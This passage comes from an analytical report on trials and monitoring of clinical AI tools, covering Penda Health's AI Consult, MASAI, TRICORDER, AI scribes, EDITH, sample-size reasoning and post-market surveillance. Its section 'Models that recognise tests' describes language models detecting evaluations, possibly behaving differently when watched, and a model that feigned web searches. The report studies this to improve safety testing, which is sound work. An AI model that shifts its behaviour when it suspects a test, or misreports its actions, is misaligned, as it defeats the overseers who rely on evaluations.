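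Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, seven about patients in the AI group and five about the others. Korom and colleagues found none in which the tool's advice had caused harm. In three of the AI group's cases, the software had given a warning that might have helped if the clinician had seen it or acted on it. One of these patients was an infant with low blood oxygen, who died. The software had issued several red alerts recommending oxygen, but nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. This was early in the first month, when red alerts did not reliably appear on the screen. The case would have counted as a success in a test of the model on stored records, because the model did recommend oxygen.

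### The trial of treatment failure

Four days after the first study ended, a different team began a stricter one in the same network. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it. The team enrolled 9,691 patients between 22 April and 16 July 2025.

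The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned hospital care, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Research assistants who did not know which group each patient was in phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and lost touch with only about 1 per cent. Pairs of Kenyan family doctors, who also did not know the patients' groups, decided which reported events were failures. This is a far better measure than the phone calls in the first study.

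Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2 per cent) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0 per cent). After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The odds of failure are the number of failures divided by the number of non-failures, and a ratio below 1 favours AI. The interval runs from 45 per cent lower odds with AI to 8 per cent higher, so the trial did not show that AI Consult either helped or harmed patients. The team had planned for a tool that would halve treatment failures, and an effect that large now looks unlikely.

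### How the raw and adjusted figures can disagree

The raw odds ratio is about 1.08, slightly worse with AI, while the adjusted ratio is 0.77, better with AI. Both can be correct because the two groups of patients were distributed differently across clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI and 401 saw one without. At the Pipeline clinic, the figures were 90 and 585. If patients at some clinics are more likely to fail treatment whoever sees them, the group with a larger share of its patients at those clinics will look worse.

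An invented example with two clinics shows the effect.

| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) | 98 of 4,000 (2.45%) |

AI reduces failures at each clinic, but the AI group has more failures overall because three-quarters of its patients come from the clinic with sicker people. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. An adjusted analysis in effect compares patients within each clinic and then combines the results. The Kenyan analysis also adjusted for differences between officers, so that one officer whose patients did unusually badly could not sway the whole result.

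The adjusted figure is probably the better estimate, since the groups were so unevenly spread across the clinics. But neither number is very reliable, because there were only 196 failures and the choice of method can move the estimate from 1.08 to 0.77. Agweyu and colleagues also report that the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured AI. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because their method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

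The adjusted figure can easily mislead in news coverage. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reports a 23 per cent decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. This figure restates the adjusted odds ratio. A listener would reasonably conclude that fewer patients in the AI group had treatment failures, but there were eight more.

The trial may have understated the tool's effect. Penda's clinicians had been able to request advice from an earlier version of AI Consult since February 2024, and half of them had just used the new version for up to 11 weeks. Unless the random draw repeated the first study's groups, many officers in the control group had recently used the tool and may have learned from it. In the first study, the share of visits in which the AI group's first draft set off a red alert fell from 45 to 35 per cent, apparently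 because clinicians had begun to avoid the mistakes it flagged. A health system that plans to randomise a tool should do so before its staff have used it.

The analysis also left out about 560 patients who saw more than one clinical officer. Some of them had come back for a follow-up review, and patients who need a review may be more likely to have had a treatment failure.

### Notes, alerts and what officers did

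A panel of six family doctors rated 2,000 of the trial's records without knowing which officers had used AI. The odds of a better rating were about 70 per cent higher with AI for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. The first study's problem is worse here, because officers could copy the software's suggestions into the record, so the model might have written part of a good treatment plan.

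The evidence that the tool improved care as well as documentation seems weaker than Agweyu and colleagues believe. They regard the ratings as strong evidence, but they found little change when they checked particular decisions. Among patients with a fever of at least 38 °C, 42 per cent in the AI group and 46 per cent in the control group received the right antibiotic treatment, which for some meant no antibiotics. Officers made a new diagnosis of high blood pressure in 4.7 per cent of eligible adults with AI and 5.5 per cent without. Chance could explain both differences, and the antibiotic comparison covered only 315 people. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the 4 cents per patient it cost to use the model. The team made that comparison only after seeing the main results, and the 4 cents excludes the cost of building and supporting the software.

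The panel also examined 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts. It rated 918 definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 neutral, and 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, including 11 in the worst category. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232.

The panel thought the officer's response was justified in only 284 cases. Of the 716 unjustified responses, at most 232 were refusals and at most 195 followed the advice in full, so in at least 289 the officer acted on only part of the advice. Persuading officers to read the alerts would not have fixed these partial responses, since the officers had evidently already read them.

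A review of red alerts can find bad advice, but it can't find problems that AI Consult failed to flag. Raters in the study by Korom and colleagues found a treatment error in 34 per cent of the visits in which AI Consult's final verdict on treatment was green. Treatment errors were twice as common when the final verdict was red, so the colours do help to identify errors. But an officer who takes green to mean that the treatment is right will, by those raters' standards, be wrong about a third of the time.

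Thirty-three patients had serious adverse events during the trial, of whom 27 went into hospital and six died. Independent reviewers did not attribute any of these events to the tool. In the main analysis, 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group had such events (adjusted odds ratio 0.77, confidence interval 0.30 to 1.94). The true effect could therefore be anything from 70 per cent lower odds of such an event to nearly double the odds. Agweyu and colleagues go too far when they call AI assistance safe in their summary. As they caution in their discussion, the lack of a difference is not evidence that care with and without it is equally safe.

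One explanation for the weak effect on patients is that many of them would have recovered anyway. Alastair Denniston, who worked on the trial, makes this point in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Better clinical reasoning can do little for patients whose illness will soon pass, such as those with a cold.

### Who paid for the Penda studies

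OpenAI funded the first study, chose the doctors who rated the visits, and helped with the analysis and writing. Of the 18 authors, ten worked for Penda, which had built a product on OpenAI's model, seven worked for OpenAI, and one worked for Nairobi County. The raters did not know which visits involved AI, which guards against the most obvious bias in the error counts but not against bias in the many choices about what to measure and emphasise.

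The Gates Foundation funded the second study, and PATH, a non-profit global health organisation, sponsored it. The foundation had no role in the design, the analysis or the decision to publish. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice while Penda was developing AI Consult, but took no part in the trial. Three of the 15 authors worked for Penda, and two of them held stock options in it. Bilal Mateen, the senior author, is PATH's chief AI officer and told NPR he was working to bring the tool to health systems around the world.

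The second study was more independent, though some of its authors still had a stake in the result. Its findings were also less favourable. Funding may not explain the difference, because the second team focused mainly on patients' outcomes and did not add incentives for officers to follow the advice.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The Swedish MASAI trial provides the best evidence so far of AI working well inside a public screening programme. Jessie Gommers and colleagues published its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (The Lancet, January 2026). The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with or without AI. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is normal in Europe. In the other group, software first scored each mammogram for cancer risk and marked suspicious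 areas for the radiologists. Two radiologists then read the mammograms with the highest scores, and one read the rest.

The main outcome was interval cancer, which is cancer diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening. Radiologists missed some of these cancers at screening, and interval cancers tend to be more dangerous than those found at screening, so they are a much better measure of harm than reading speed or agreement between readers. There were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group, a 12 per cent lower rate with AI. Chance could explain the difference, but the trial aimed to show that AI-supported reading was not appreciably worse, and it did.

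Screening with AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent without it, and did not produce more false alarms. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI reduced the number of readings radiologists had to do by 44 per cent.

Radiologists found 338 cancers at screening in the AI group and 262 in the control group, a difference of 76, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other additional cancers would presumably have been found at the next screening or later, and those women may well benefit from earlier treatment. Others might never have caused any trouble, and for those women detection meant unnecessary surgery or drugs. Both kinds raise the detection rate, so only longer follow-up can show how many women there were of each.

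### Tools that staff can leave in a drawer

In MASAI, the software decided how many radiologists would read each mammogram, so it automatically affected every woman in the AI group, whereas many other tools depend on a busy clinician choosing to use them.

The TRICORDER trial in London tested a stethoscope that records the heart's sounds and electrical activity and uses AI to check for heart failure, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm) and diseased heart valves. Mihir Kelshiker, Patrik Bächtiger and colleagues randomised 205 general practices, gave the stethoscopes to 96 of them, and presented the results at the European Society of Cardiology's congress in August 2025. Over a year, the practices with the stethoscopes did not diagnose significantly more heart failure than the others. By the end, about 70 per cent of the practices given the stethoscopes had stopped using them or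 were using them only occasionally.

Headlines about the trial mostly reported a different comparison. The patients examined with the stethoscope, about 12,700 in all, were more than twice as likely to be diagnosed with heart failure as similar patients at the control practices, and more than three times as likely to be diagnosed with atrial fibrillation. Some of this may be a real benefit. But doctors tended to use the device when a patient had symptoms such as breathlessness, and matching patients on their records cannot fully capture what made a doctor suspicious. Comparing whole practices avoids this problem, so a health service thinking of buying thousands of stethoscopes should look at that comparison first.

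Two American trials of AI note-taking software also found that clinicians used it for a minority of their work. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Paul Lukac and colleagues randomly assigned 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) to one of two commercial products or to neither for two months. Doctors with the first product, Nabla, spent 9.5 per cent less time writing each note than the control group. Doctors with the second, Microsoft's DAX, did not clearly save time. Doctors used the products in about 30 per cent of visits. If all the time Nabla saved came from those visits, it cut writing time in them by roughly a third. The doctors reported that the drafts occasionally contained clinically significant inaccuracies.

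Majid Afshar and colleagues ran the other trial at the University of Wisconsin, where 66 clinicians were given Abridge, software that drafts clinical notes, at different, randomly chosen times over 24 weeks. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence to Improve Health Practitioner Well-Being* (2025) reports that scores for exhaustion and disengagement improved clearly, but the gain in professional fulfilment did not reach the trial's threshold for significance. Abridge drafted 38 per cent of all notes written during the trial, including those written while some clinicians were still waiting for access.

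These results are useful to an employer worried about burnout, but a safety evaluator would want to know how often a wrong dose or a missing allergy in a draft gets past the doctor and reaches the patient. That was not the main question in either trial.

### Britain's breast screening trial

The NHS has now started EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health), a trial several times the size of MASAI. The universities of Cambridge and Warwick lead it, with £10 million from the National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR), the government's health research funder. Its entry in a public trial registry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), gives a target of 660,000 women at about 30 screening centres, though press reports usually say nearly 700,000 women.

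EDITH randomly assigns each clinic day at a centre to one of three ways of reading mammograms. All the women who attend that day have their mammograms read that way, unless they opt out of the study.

- In the control group, two human experts read each mammogram.
- In the first AI group, one expert reads it and the software then acts as the second reader.
- In the second AI group, the software goes first. One expert reads the mammograms that it considers low-risk, and two read the others.

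Another expert or a panel settles disagreements about whether to call a woman back for more tests. At least one person looks at every image in every group.

Randomising days instead of centres has a large statistical advantage. If 50 women attended on a typical day, the trial would have about 13,000 small clusters, whereas randomising centres would give it 30 large ones. But the same people read mammograms in all three groups. Someone who spent Monday looking at areas marked by software may read differently on Tuesday, which would shrink the differences between groups. The researchers plan to study how readers behave.

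The researchers randomly assign one AI product to each centre. With 30 centres and several products, too few centres will use each product for a reliable ranking by results. The team therefore plans to run all the products on the same stored mammograms towards the end of the trial, much as the London researchers did with eye-screening software. Women whose mammograms the software cannot read, for example because of breast implants, get the usual two readers but still count in the group their clinic day was assigned to. This is the right choice, because the NHS would also have to screen these women in a national rollout.

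The main outcomes are the numbers of cancers detected and women called back. The researchers would regard one extra cancer per 1,000 women as a meaningful gain, a figure they took from MASAI's early results, and would accept up to two extra women called back per 1,000. Across the roughly 2.1 million women Britain screens each year, these margins would mean about 2,100 more cancers found and up to 4,200 more women called back.

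The trial started late. When the government announced it in February 2025, the BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reported that testing of five AI products would start that April. The registry entry later listed May 2026 for the first recruits. In November 2026, Cambridgeshire became the first area to start, according to Zhang's report for the Xinhua news agency, *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (2026). Recruitment was under way by 4 December, when The Cancer Letter published *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026), but there are no results yet.

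### The screening platform

Trials like EDITH are difficult partly because images have to be moved from each hospital's systems into the AI software. NHS England is building a shared cloud system for this, the AI research screening platform (AIR-SP). Digital Health's *NHSE to launch £6m AI research screening platform* (2025) describes a single environment that will hold many AI tools and connect securely to every NHS trust. The NIHR is paying £6 million for it. Without such a platform, temporary computing arrangements can cost a study up to £3.5 million, according to Healthcare Management's *AI to be trialled at 'unprecedented' scale across NHS screening*. The government expects to save £2 million to £3 million on every multi-site study, so two or three studies would cover the platform's cost.

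Of the systems in these trials, AIR-SP comes closest to the lasting, shared connection that a testbed would need. It would make it practical to test a new version of a product without approaching 30 hospitals again. It does not by itself provide a control group or evaluators who are free to publish. It also handles only screening images, so a tool like AI Consult, which reads a record while the clinician is still writing it, would need a different and more difficult connection.

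In September 2025, NHS England expected the platform to take about two years to build and be ready for research in 2027, with EDITH as its first user. EDITH began recruiting before then, so unless the platform was finished early, EDITH's first centre had to start without it. NHS England's planned merger into the health department could also give the platform a new owner in the year it launches.

### Process, outcomes and actual use

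The table compares the completed trials. "Process" covers what staff did, including the diagnoses they made, and "outcomes" covers what then happened to patients.

| Trial | Process | Patients' outcomes | Actual use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Consult, Korom and colleagues | 16% fewer diagnostic and 13% fewer treatment errors | No clear difference, most answers missing | Poor at first, better after coaching |
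| AI Consult, Agweyu and colleagues | Better notes, little change in specific decisions | No clear difference in treatment failure | Officers fully followed 20% of the red alerts reviewed |
| MASAI | More cancers found, 44% fewer readings | Interval cancers no worse, perhaps fewer | Built into every screening |
| TRICORDER | No clear rise in heart failure diagnoses | Not the main question | 70% of practices stopped or used it rarely |
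| Note-taking, UCLA | 9.5% less writing time with one of two products | Not the main question | About 30% of visits |
| Note-taking, Wisconsin | Less exhaustion among clinicians | Not the main question | 38% of notes |

Most of the tools improved some part of the care process, but none clearly improved patients' outcomes. In LungIMPACT, the NHS trial of AI for chest X-rays, radiologists' reports came sooner but cancer treatment did not. The Penda studies suggest one reason. Raters in the first study found treatment errors in about half of visits, while treatment failed for only about 2 per cent of patients in the second. Most of what doctors mark as errors evidently does not lead to treatment failure within two weeks, so a tool could prevent many errors but few failures.

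If errors can fall while patients' outcomes barely change, good process figures cannot rule out rare but serious harm, because the few errors that injure people may not be the ones the tool prevents. For example, a tool might improve thousands of notes and still give false reassurance about an infant who needs oxygen.

Clinicians' use of the tools varied far more than the quality of the software would suggest. It was highest in MASAI, where the tool was part of the procedure, and lowest where clinicians had to pick up a device or start an app. But when staff cannot ignore a tool, its mistakes can affect every patient. A doctor who forgets to use an AI stethoscope misses its benefits but also avoids its errors. In MASAI, if the software gave a mammogram a low score, no second radiologist looked at it.

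EDITH should eventually measure all three outcomes in a public health system: how readers behave, how many cancers they find and how many interval cancers follow. But British women are screened every three years, so the interval cancers will take three years to appear, and the researchers plan their first main analysis before then. If that analysis shows more cancers found for less work, the NHS will be under pressure to adopt AI reading nationally before anyone knows which cancers the software missed.

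## Which harms a trial in routine care can detect

In the second trial at Penda Health in Kenya, treatment failed for about 2 per cent of patients, with or without the AI tool. If a similar tool raised the rate from 2.0 to 2.5 per cent, a trial of that size, with about 9,300 patients, would probably miss the rise. In a health system with ten million visits a year, the same rise would mean 50,000 extra treatment failures annually.

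### How many patients a trial needs

If evaluators compare two groups of equal size, each group needs roughly this many patients:

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the failure rates without and with the tool. Evaluators choose *z*₁ to limit false alarms, usually setting it to 1.96, which gives a 5 per cent chance of declaring a difference in either direction when there is none (a 5 per cent two-sided test). They choose *z*₂ to limit missed effects, usually setting it to 0.84, which gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size (80 per cent power).

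For a rise from 2.0 to 2.5 per cent, the first term is 7.84, the square brackets come to 0.0440, and the squared difference is 0.000025, so each group needs about 13,800 patients. Small differences require large groups because the formula divides by the square of the difference. Agweyu and colleagues designed the Penda trial to detect a fall from 2 to 1 per cent, which by the same formula requires about 2,300 patients in each group.

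Patients who share a clinician tend to have similar results, so evaluators multiply *n* by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC, where *m* is the average number of patients per clinician. The ICC, or intracluster correlation coefficient, is the correlation between the results of patients who share a clinician (written as ρ in the earlier example with clinics).

Penda's clinicians had about 91 patients each in the trial. If the ICC is 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 90 × 0.01 = 1.9, and the required sample rises to about 26,000 patients in each group. Agweyu and colleagues planned for a design effect of 1.5, which implies an ICC of just under 0.006 and would lower the required sample to about 20,700. Most evaluators have to guess the ICC before a trial starts, but those running a testbed could estimate it from the records of the clinics they plan to use.

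Running the Penda trial for longer would not have solved the problem. With an ICC of 0.01, one clinician's patients, however many, provide no more information than 100 independent patients. The 52 clinicians who had the tool could therefore never have supplied the equivalent of more than 5,200 of the 13,800 needed. At 91 patients per clinician, the trial would need nearly 290 clinicians in each group, or about 52,000 patients in total. A small private network cannot provide that many clinicians, but the NHS could. Its breast screening trial, EDITH, has a target of 660,000 women.

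Hospital admissions and deaths are rarer than treatment failures, so detecting a change in them takes an even larger trial. They affected about 0.4 per cent of Penda's control group. Detecting a rise to 0.5 per cent would take about 70,000 patients in each group, before adjusting for clustering. Agweyu and colleagues report an independent estimate that detecting modest differences in such events would take more than 100,000 patients. The trial's partners decided not to extend it.

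### What zero cases can rule out

Evaluators who find no cases of a harm that they could trace to the tool, such as a death caused by its advice, can still calculate how common that harm might be. If each patient has a probability *p* of suffering it, the chance that none of *n* independent patients suffers it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*, so evaluators take 3/*n* as the upper 95 per cent limit on the risk. This is the rule of three, which drug companies use for side effects that never appeared in their trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

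In the Penda trial's main analysis, 4,693 patients saw a clinician who had the tool, and reviewers attributed no serious harm to it. The upper limit on the rate of such harm is therefore 3/4,693, or about 1 in 1,560. A harm that affected one patient in 5,000 would have had roughly a 40 per cent chance of not appearing in the trial, but it would injure 2,000 people over ten million visits.

Even this limit depends on correct attribution. Fourteen patients in the AI group died or were hospitalised, and if the tool caused just one of those events, the limit rises to about 1 in 990. Reviewers can recognise a wrong dose that a clinician copied from the software much more easily than a green light that led a clinician to stop looking. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly, and for how long, researchers looked for harms when they report zero events. Here the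 researchers followed patients for only 14 days, too short for most missed cancers to come to light.

Many harms also occur without the tool, so counting cases in one group is not enough. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of an inhaled painkiller in 1,250 patients. If none had liver trouble, the rule of three would put the risk below 1 in 417. But the researchers expected a few cases even without the drug, so they added a control group of similar size. Evaluators of AI tools will usually need a control group too, since clinicians also miss diagnoses without software.

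The rule also applies to subgroups, where the limits are much weaker. Penda's AI group included 260 infants under one year old and 64 people over 55. With no attributable harm in either subgroup, the upper limits are about 1 in 87 for the infants and 1 in 21 for the older patients. The limit for the older patients is too weak for the trial to count as evidence that the tool is safe for them.

Early safety checks have the same weakness. The trial's independent safety board held its first review after 1,000 patients had enrolled, about half of whom would have had the tool. If the board had found no harms attributable to the tool at that point, that would have ruled out only risks above roughly 1 in 170.

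### One model in every clinic

The rule of three also assumes that cases are independent. If a careless clinician follows bad advice, several of that clinician's patients may suffer while patients elsewhere do not. Because of this clustering, 4,693 patients provide less reassurance than the same number of independent patients would. If the design effect of 1.9 applied to serious harms, they would count as about 2,500 independent patients, and the limit would be about 1 in 820.

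A fault in the model is worse because every clinic uses the same model. If an update made the software misread children's weights, every child whose clinician relied on it would be at risk on the same day. For this type of fault, Penda's 12-week trial of one product is closer to a single observation than to 4,693. With *n* = 1, the calculation behind the rule of three gives an upper limit of 95 per cent, which offers no reassurance.

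Buying models from several companies protects patients less than one might expect, because many models can make dangerous errors on the same questions. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, gave 34 models 200 multiple-choice questions about radiology. Without reference material, the models chose an answer that could seriously harm a patient on an average of 12 per cent of questions. But on each of the 15 worst questions, between 53 and 97 per cent of the models chose such an answer.

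Wind and colleagues also combined models in groups of three that decided by majority vote. On 5.9 per cent of questions, all three models gave the same wrong answer, which the researchers call synchronised failure. The average model got 26.5 per cent of the questions wrong. If three such models erred independently, all three would be wrong on fewer than 2 per cent of questions, and would give the same wrong answer even less often. Multiple-choice questions exaggerate this agreement because they offer only a few wrong answers. Even so, a hospital that uses a second model to check the first should not assume that the two will fail on different patients.

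A mistake that recurs in every clinic is easier to recognise as a pattern than a hundred unrelated slips, and one correction can fix it everywhere. Evaluators can also look for such mistakes before a trial by running the model on stored records of unusual patients, who might appear only once or twice in a trial of ordinary visits.

### When the model changes during a trial

A developer may replace the model before a trial has enough patients. Suppose the first version of a tool raises treatment failures from 2.0 to 2.5 per cent, and a second version, installed halfway through, lowers them to 1.5 per cent. Averaged over the whole trial, the failure rate will be 2.0 per cent in both groups, so the trial will miss both the harm from the first version and the benefit of the second. A harmful late update is also easy to miss. If it doubles failures in the last week of a 12-week trial, the overall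 rate rises only from 2.0 to about 2.2 per cent.

Published trials already lag well behind the products. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, found 84 randomised trials among 11,628 papers on language models in healthcare. In the 58 trials that named a model in the title or abstract, the median gap between the model's release and the trial's publication was 21 months. Only half of those 58 gave enough detail in the title or abstract to identify the model's version.

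Bin Tareaf and colleagues blame the lag more on researchers' choice of models than on the length of trials. Among studies of models still under development, they found that randomised trials lagged no further behind than other studies. But that comparison included only 22 trials and probably understates the effect of trial length. The longer a trial takes, the more likely its model is to be discontinued before the results appear, so excluding discontinued models also excludes many slow trials.

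The simplest remedy is to keep the model version fixed. Agweyu and colleagues used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o with fixed settings and instructions. *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (2026), which tests software that finds suitable trials for patients, recommends treating any substantial change to the model, its instructions or its data sources as a new version that each site must check again. Even a fixed version can give different answers to the same input, so McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, also recommend running each case several times.

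Testing a fixed version gives the clearest answer, but that version may no longer be on sale. Keeping the version unchanged also creates an ethical problem if the developer finds a dangerous fault during the trial. The evaluators would have to allow the repair, record its date and report results from before and after it separately.

A trial can also test a policy of updating the tool. Some clinics, chosen at random, get the tool with all its updates, and the others continue as before. This measures the effect of the service a hospital would buy. Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu (2025), in *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems*, go further and propose models that keep learning from their users and from patients' results during the trial. They count the users, the screen layout and the updating process as part of what the trial tests, and argue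 that evaluators need not separate the effects of each part.

That may satisfy a hospital deciding whether to buy, but a safety evaluator who finds harm needs to know which part caused it. Continual learning can also introduce new faults. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026) describes a sepsis model whose warnings lead doctors to treat high-risk patients early, so more of them survive. If the developer retrains the model on those records, the model may learn that such patients are at low risk and stop warning doctors about them. *Clinical Trial Design and Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* also warns that an unvalidated update during a trial can endanger patients. A policy trial should therefore specify the checks that each update must pass before it reaches a clinic.

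Rosenthal and colleagues accept that the benefits of continual learning may not justify the risks in surgical robots or systems that act without human supervision. They point out that cancer researchers and others have run adaptive trials for over 30 years. Those trials are a weaker precedent for continual learning than they appear, because they change which patients get which dose while the drug stays the same.

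Fosset and colleagues favour methods drawn from adaptive platform trials such as RECOVERY. Versions of a tool could enter and leave the trial as drugs did in RECOVERY. Evaluators would get a separate result for each version, but they would also need enough patients for each one. At 26,000 patients per version, a product with four releases a year would need 104,000 patients annually, plus controls. Evaluators must compare each version with control patients from the same period, or seasonal and staffing changes will distort the comparison, as they do in before-and-after studies.

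A fixed version with dated safety repairs seems the best default for a tool that could seriously injure patients. A policy trial suits low-risk software that changes often, such as note-taking tools. A platform trial makes most sense for a few major versions or competing products, since no health system could run a full trial of every minor release.

### Which hazards show up in care

Even a very large trial can detect only harms that arise in the care it observes and that somebody measures.

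| Hazard | Can a trial in care show it? | What evaluators need |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice | Yes, if it is fairly common | Expert review of cases, including those with no warning |
| Over-reliance by staff | Yes | A record of what staff saw and did |
| Drift | Sometimes | Follow-up over months or years |
| Harm to a subgroup | Only if the subgroup is large | Enough patients in that subgroup |
| Deliberate deception | Mostly not | Logs of the model's actions, and staged tests |
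| Misuse outside medicine | No | Tests by security and weapons specialists |
| Rare catastrophic failure | Mostly not | Stress tests and safeguards that limit the damage |

Over-reliance, or automation bias, means accepting a wrong output because a computer produced it. Evaluators can detect it by running the tool silently in the control group, as Penda did in its first study, and finding the cases in which it would have given bad advice. If clinicians who saw such advice made more mistakes than those it was hidden from, the advice probably misled them. Any loss of skill from relying on the tool would take years to appear.

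Drift is a decline in performance as patients, equipment or medical practice change. A 12-week trial will probably miss it, and a longer one may span a change in how doctors define the illness. Fosset and colleagues give the example of sepsis, whose international definition changed in 2016. A trial running at the time could have counted a different set of patients as having sepsis afterwards.

A trial can in principle detect harm to a subgroup, but each subgroup must meet the sample-size requirement on its own. People over 55 made up 1.5 per cent of Penda's patients. Detecting a rise from 2.0 to 2.5 per cent among them would take a trial with nearly a million patients in each arm, unless evaluators recruited a higher share of older people.

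Misuse outside medicine does not appear in patients' records. A model that helps nurses write discharge letters might also help a criminal attack a bank, and evaluators would not learn this from a year of flawless use in a hospital. Rare catastrophes are hard to detect because a trial would need so many cases. By the rule of three, evaluators would need about 30 million cases to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure that happens once in 10 million.

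### Models that recognise tests

AI companies look for deception mainly with staged tests, such as giving a model a task that it could secretly sabotage. Language models can often distinguish these tests from real use, and this problem is growing. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, the result is a poor guide to its behaviour in a hospital, and real care might give a truer picture. This concern doesn't apply to software that only scores mammograms or photographs of the eye.

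In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or real use. The models' AUC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The newest model from each of three companies did better than its predecessors. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it examined also distinguish the two kinds of input in their internal activity.

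A model that can recognise a test does not necessarily act on that recognition, but OpenAI says that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some tests of models' behaviour. Li and colleagues point out that a model that detects a test might behave well, or might behave badly because it infers that nothing real is at stake.

The best evidence for using real cases comes from *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The OpenAI researchers took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details and had a new model write the next reply. When they asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9 per cent of those from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4 per cent of real conversations and a similar share of the simulated ones.

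This method also predicted how often most kinds of misbehaviour would occur after release, usually to within a factor of five. One exception was a mild form of deception, in which a model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations for GPT-5.4 and later found 35.2. Real use can therefore expose some deception, but the researchers found this kind by examining the model's reasoning and actions, so a clinical trial that recorded only patients' outcomes would have missed it.

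A health system could use the same method before an update by running the new version on recent notes in a secure environment and comparing its replies with the old version's. Because the notes would be real, they would contain few clues that the model was being tested. Evaluators would still need to keep signs of the study out of the record. In the VA's diuretic trial, for instance, each patient's assignment appeared in the record as a note, which a language model would also have read.

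Ordinary cases also give a model few opportunities for serious misconduct. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) built simulated coding sessions that the best model they tested could tell from real ones only 62 per cent of the time; guessing would score 50 per cent. The models identified the sessions as tests much more often when the researchers added chances to sabotage safety research. The researchers found no sabotage, but they caution that a model might misbehave only when confident it would not be caught. Such a model could help thousands of patients without incident, and the trial would not reveal the risk.

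Evaluators also can't rely on a model's output to show whether it has detected a test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model mentions being tested during safety tests with how often it does so in real use, but notes that the absence of such mentions is no evidence that the model hasn't detected a test. Penda's clinicians knew they were in a trial, because they gave written consent and could see whether they had the tool, so they may have taken more care during the trial than they would afterwards.

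To test whether a model would deceive a doctor, researchers have to give it an opportunity to do so, and they cannot ethically do that with a real patient's treatment. They could instead build the test from anonymised hospital records, which would make the setting more convincing, but the results of Souly and colleagues suggest that the temptation itself might still reveal that the scenario is a test.

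## Monitoring AI after it enters use

After a trial ends, hospitals keep using the tool, often in newer versions and on kinds of patients the trial did not include. Rare injuries, slow drift and faulty updates may appear only then. Post-market surveillance is the regulators' term for collecting safety and performance data on a product in use. For AI, it depends on a series of steps, and a gap in an early step can make later ones impossible.

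### From a log entry to a decision to stop

Suppose a hospital uses a tool to draft discharge letters, and an update in May makes it leave out some drug allergies. The hospital has to do five things to catch this.

1. Record when staff used the tool, for which patient, and which version they used. Otherwise nobody can separate the May drafts from the April ones, or from letters that doctors wrote themselves.
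2. Link each draft to what the doctor did with it and what then happened to the patient, perhaps at another hospital.
3. Notice that missing allergies have become more common.
4. Investigate. The update may be to blame, but so may a new ward with unusual patients, or doctors who have stopped checking.
5. Stop the tool or go back to the April version, and warn the doctors whose patients have a faulty letter. Somebody needs the authority to do this quickly.

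Noticing the change is partly a statistical problem. Suppose staff use the tool 20,000 times a month and normally have to add a missing allergy to 20 of the drafts. The monthly count will typically differ from 20 by about √20, or 4.5, by chance. A common rule is to raise an alarm when a count exceeds its average by three times this amount, which here means 34 or more. The hospital would then get a false alarm about once in 30 years. If the update doubles the error rate, the chance of an alarm in the first month is about 85 per cent. But if the update raises the rate by a quarter, the chance is only 5 per cent a month, and the hospital would wait 20 months on average for an alarm.

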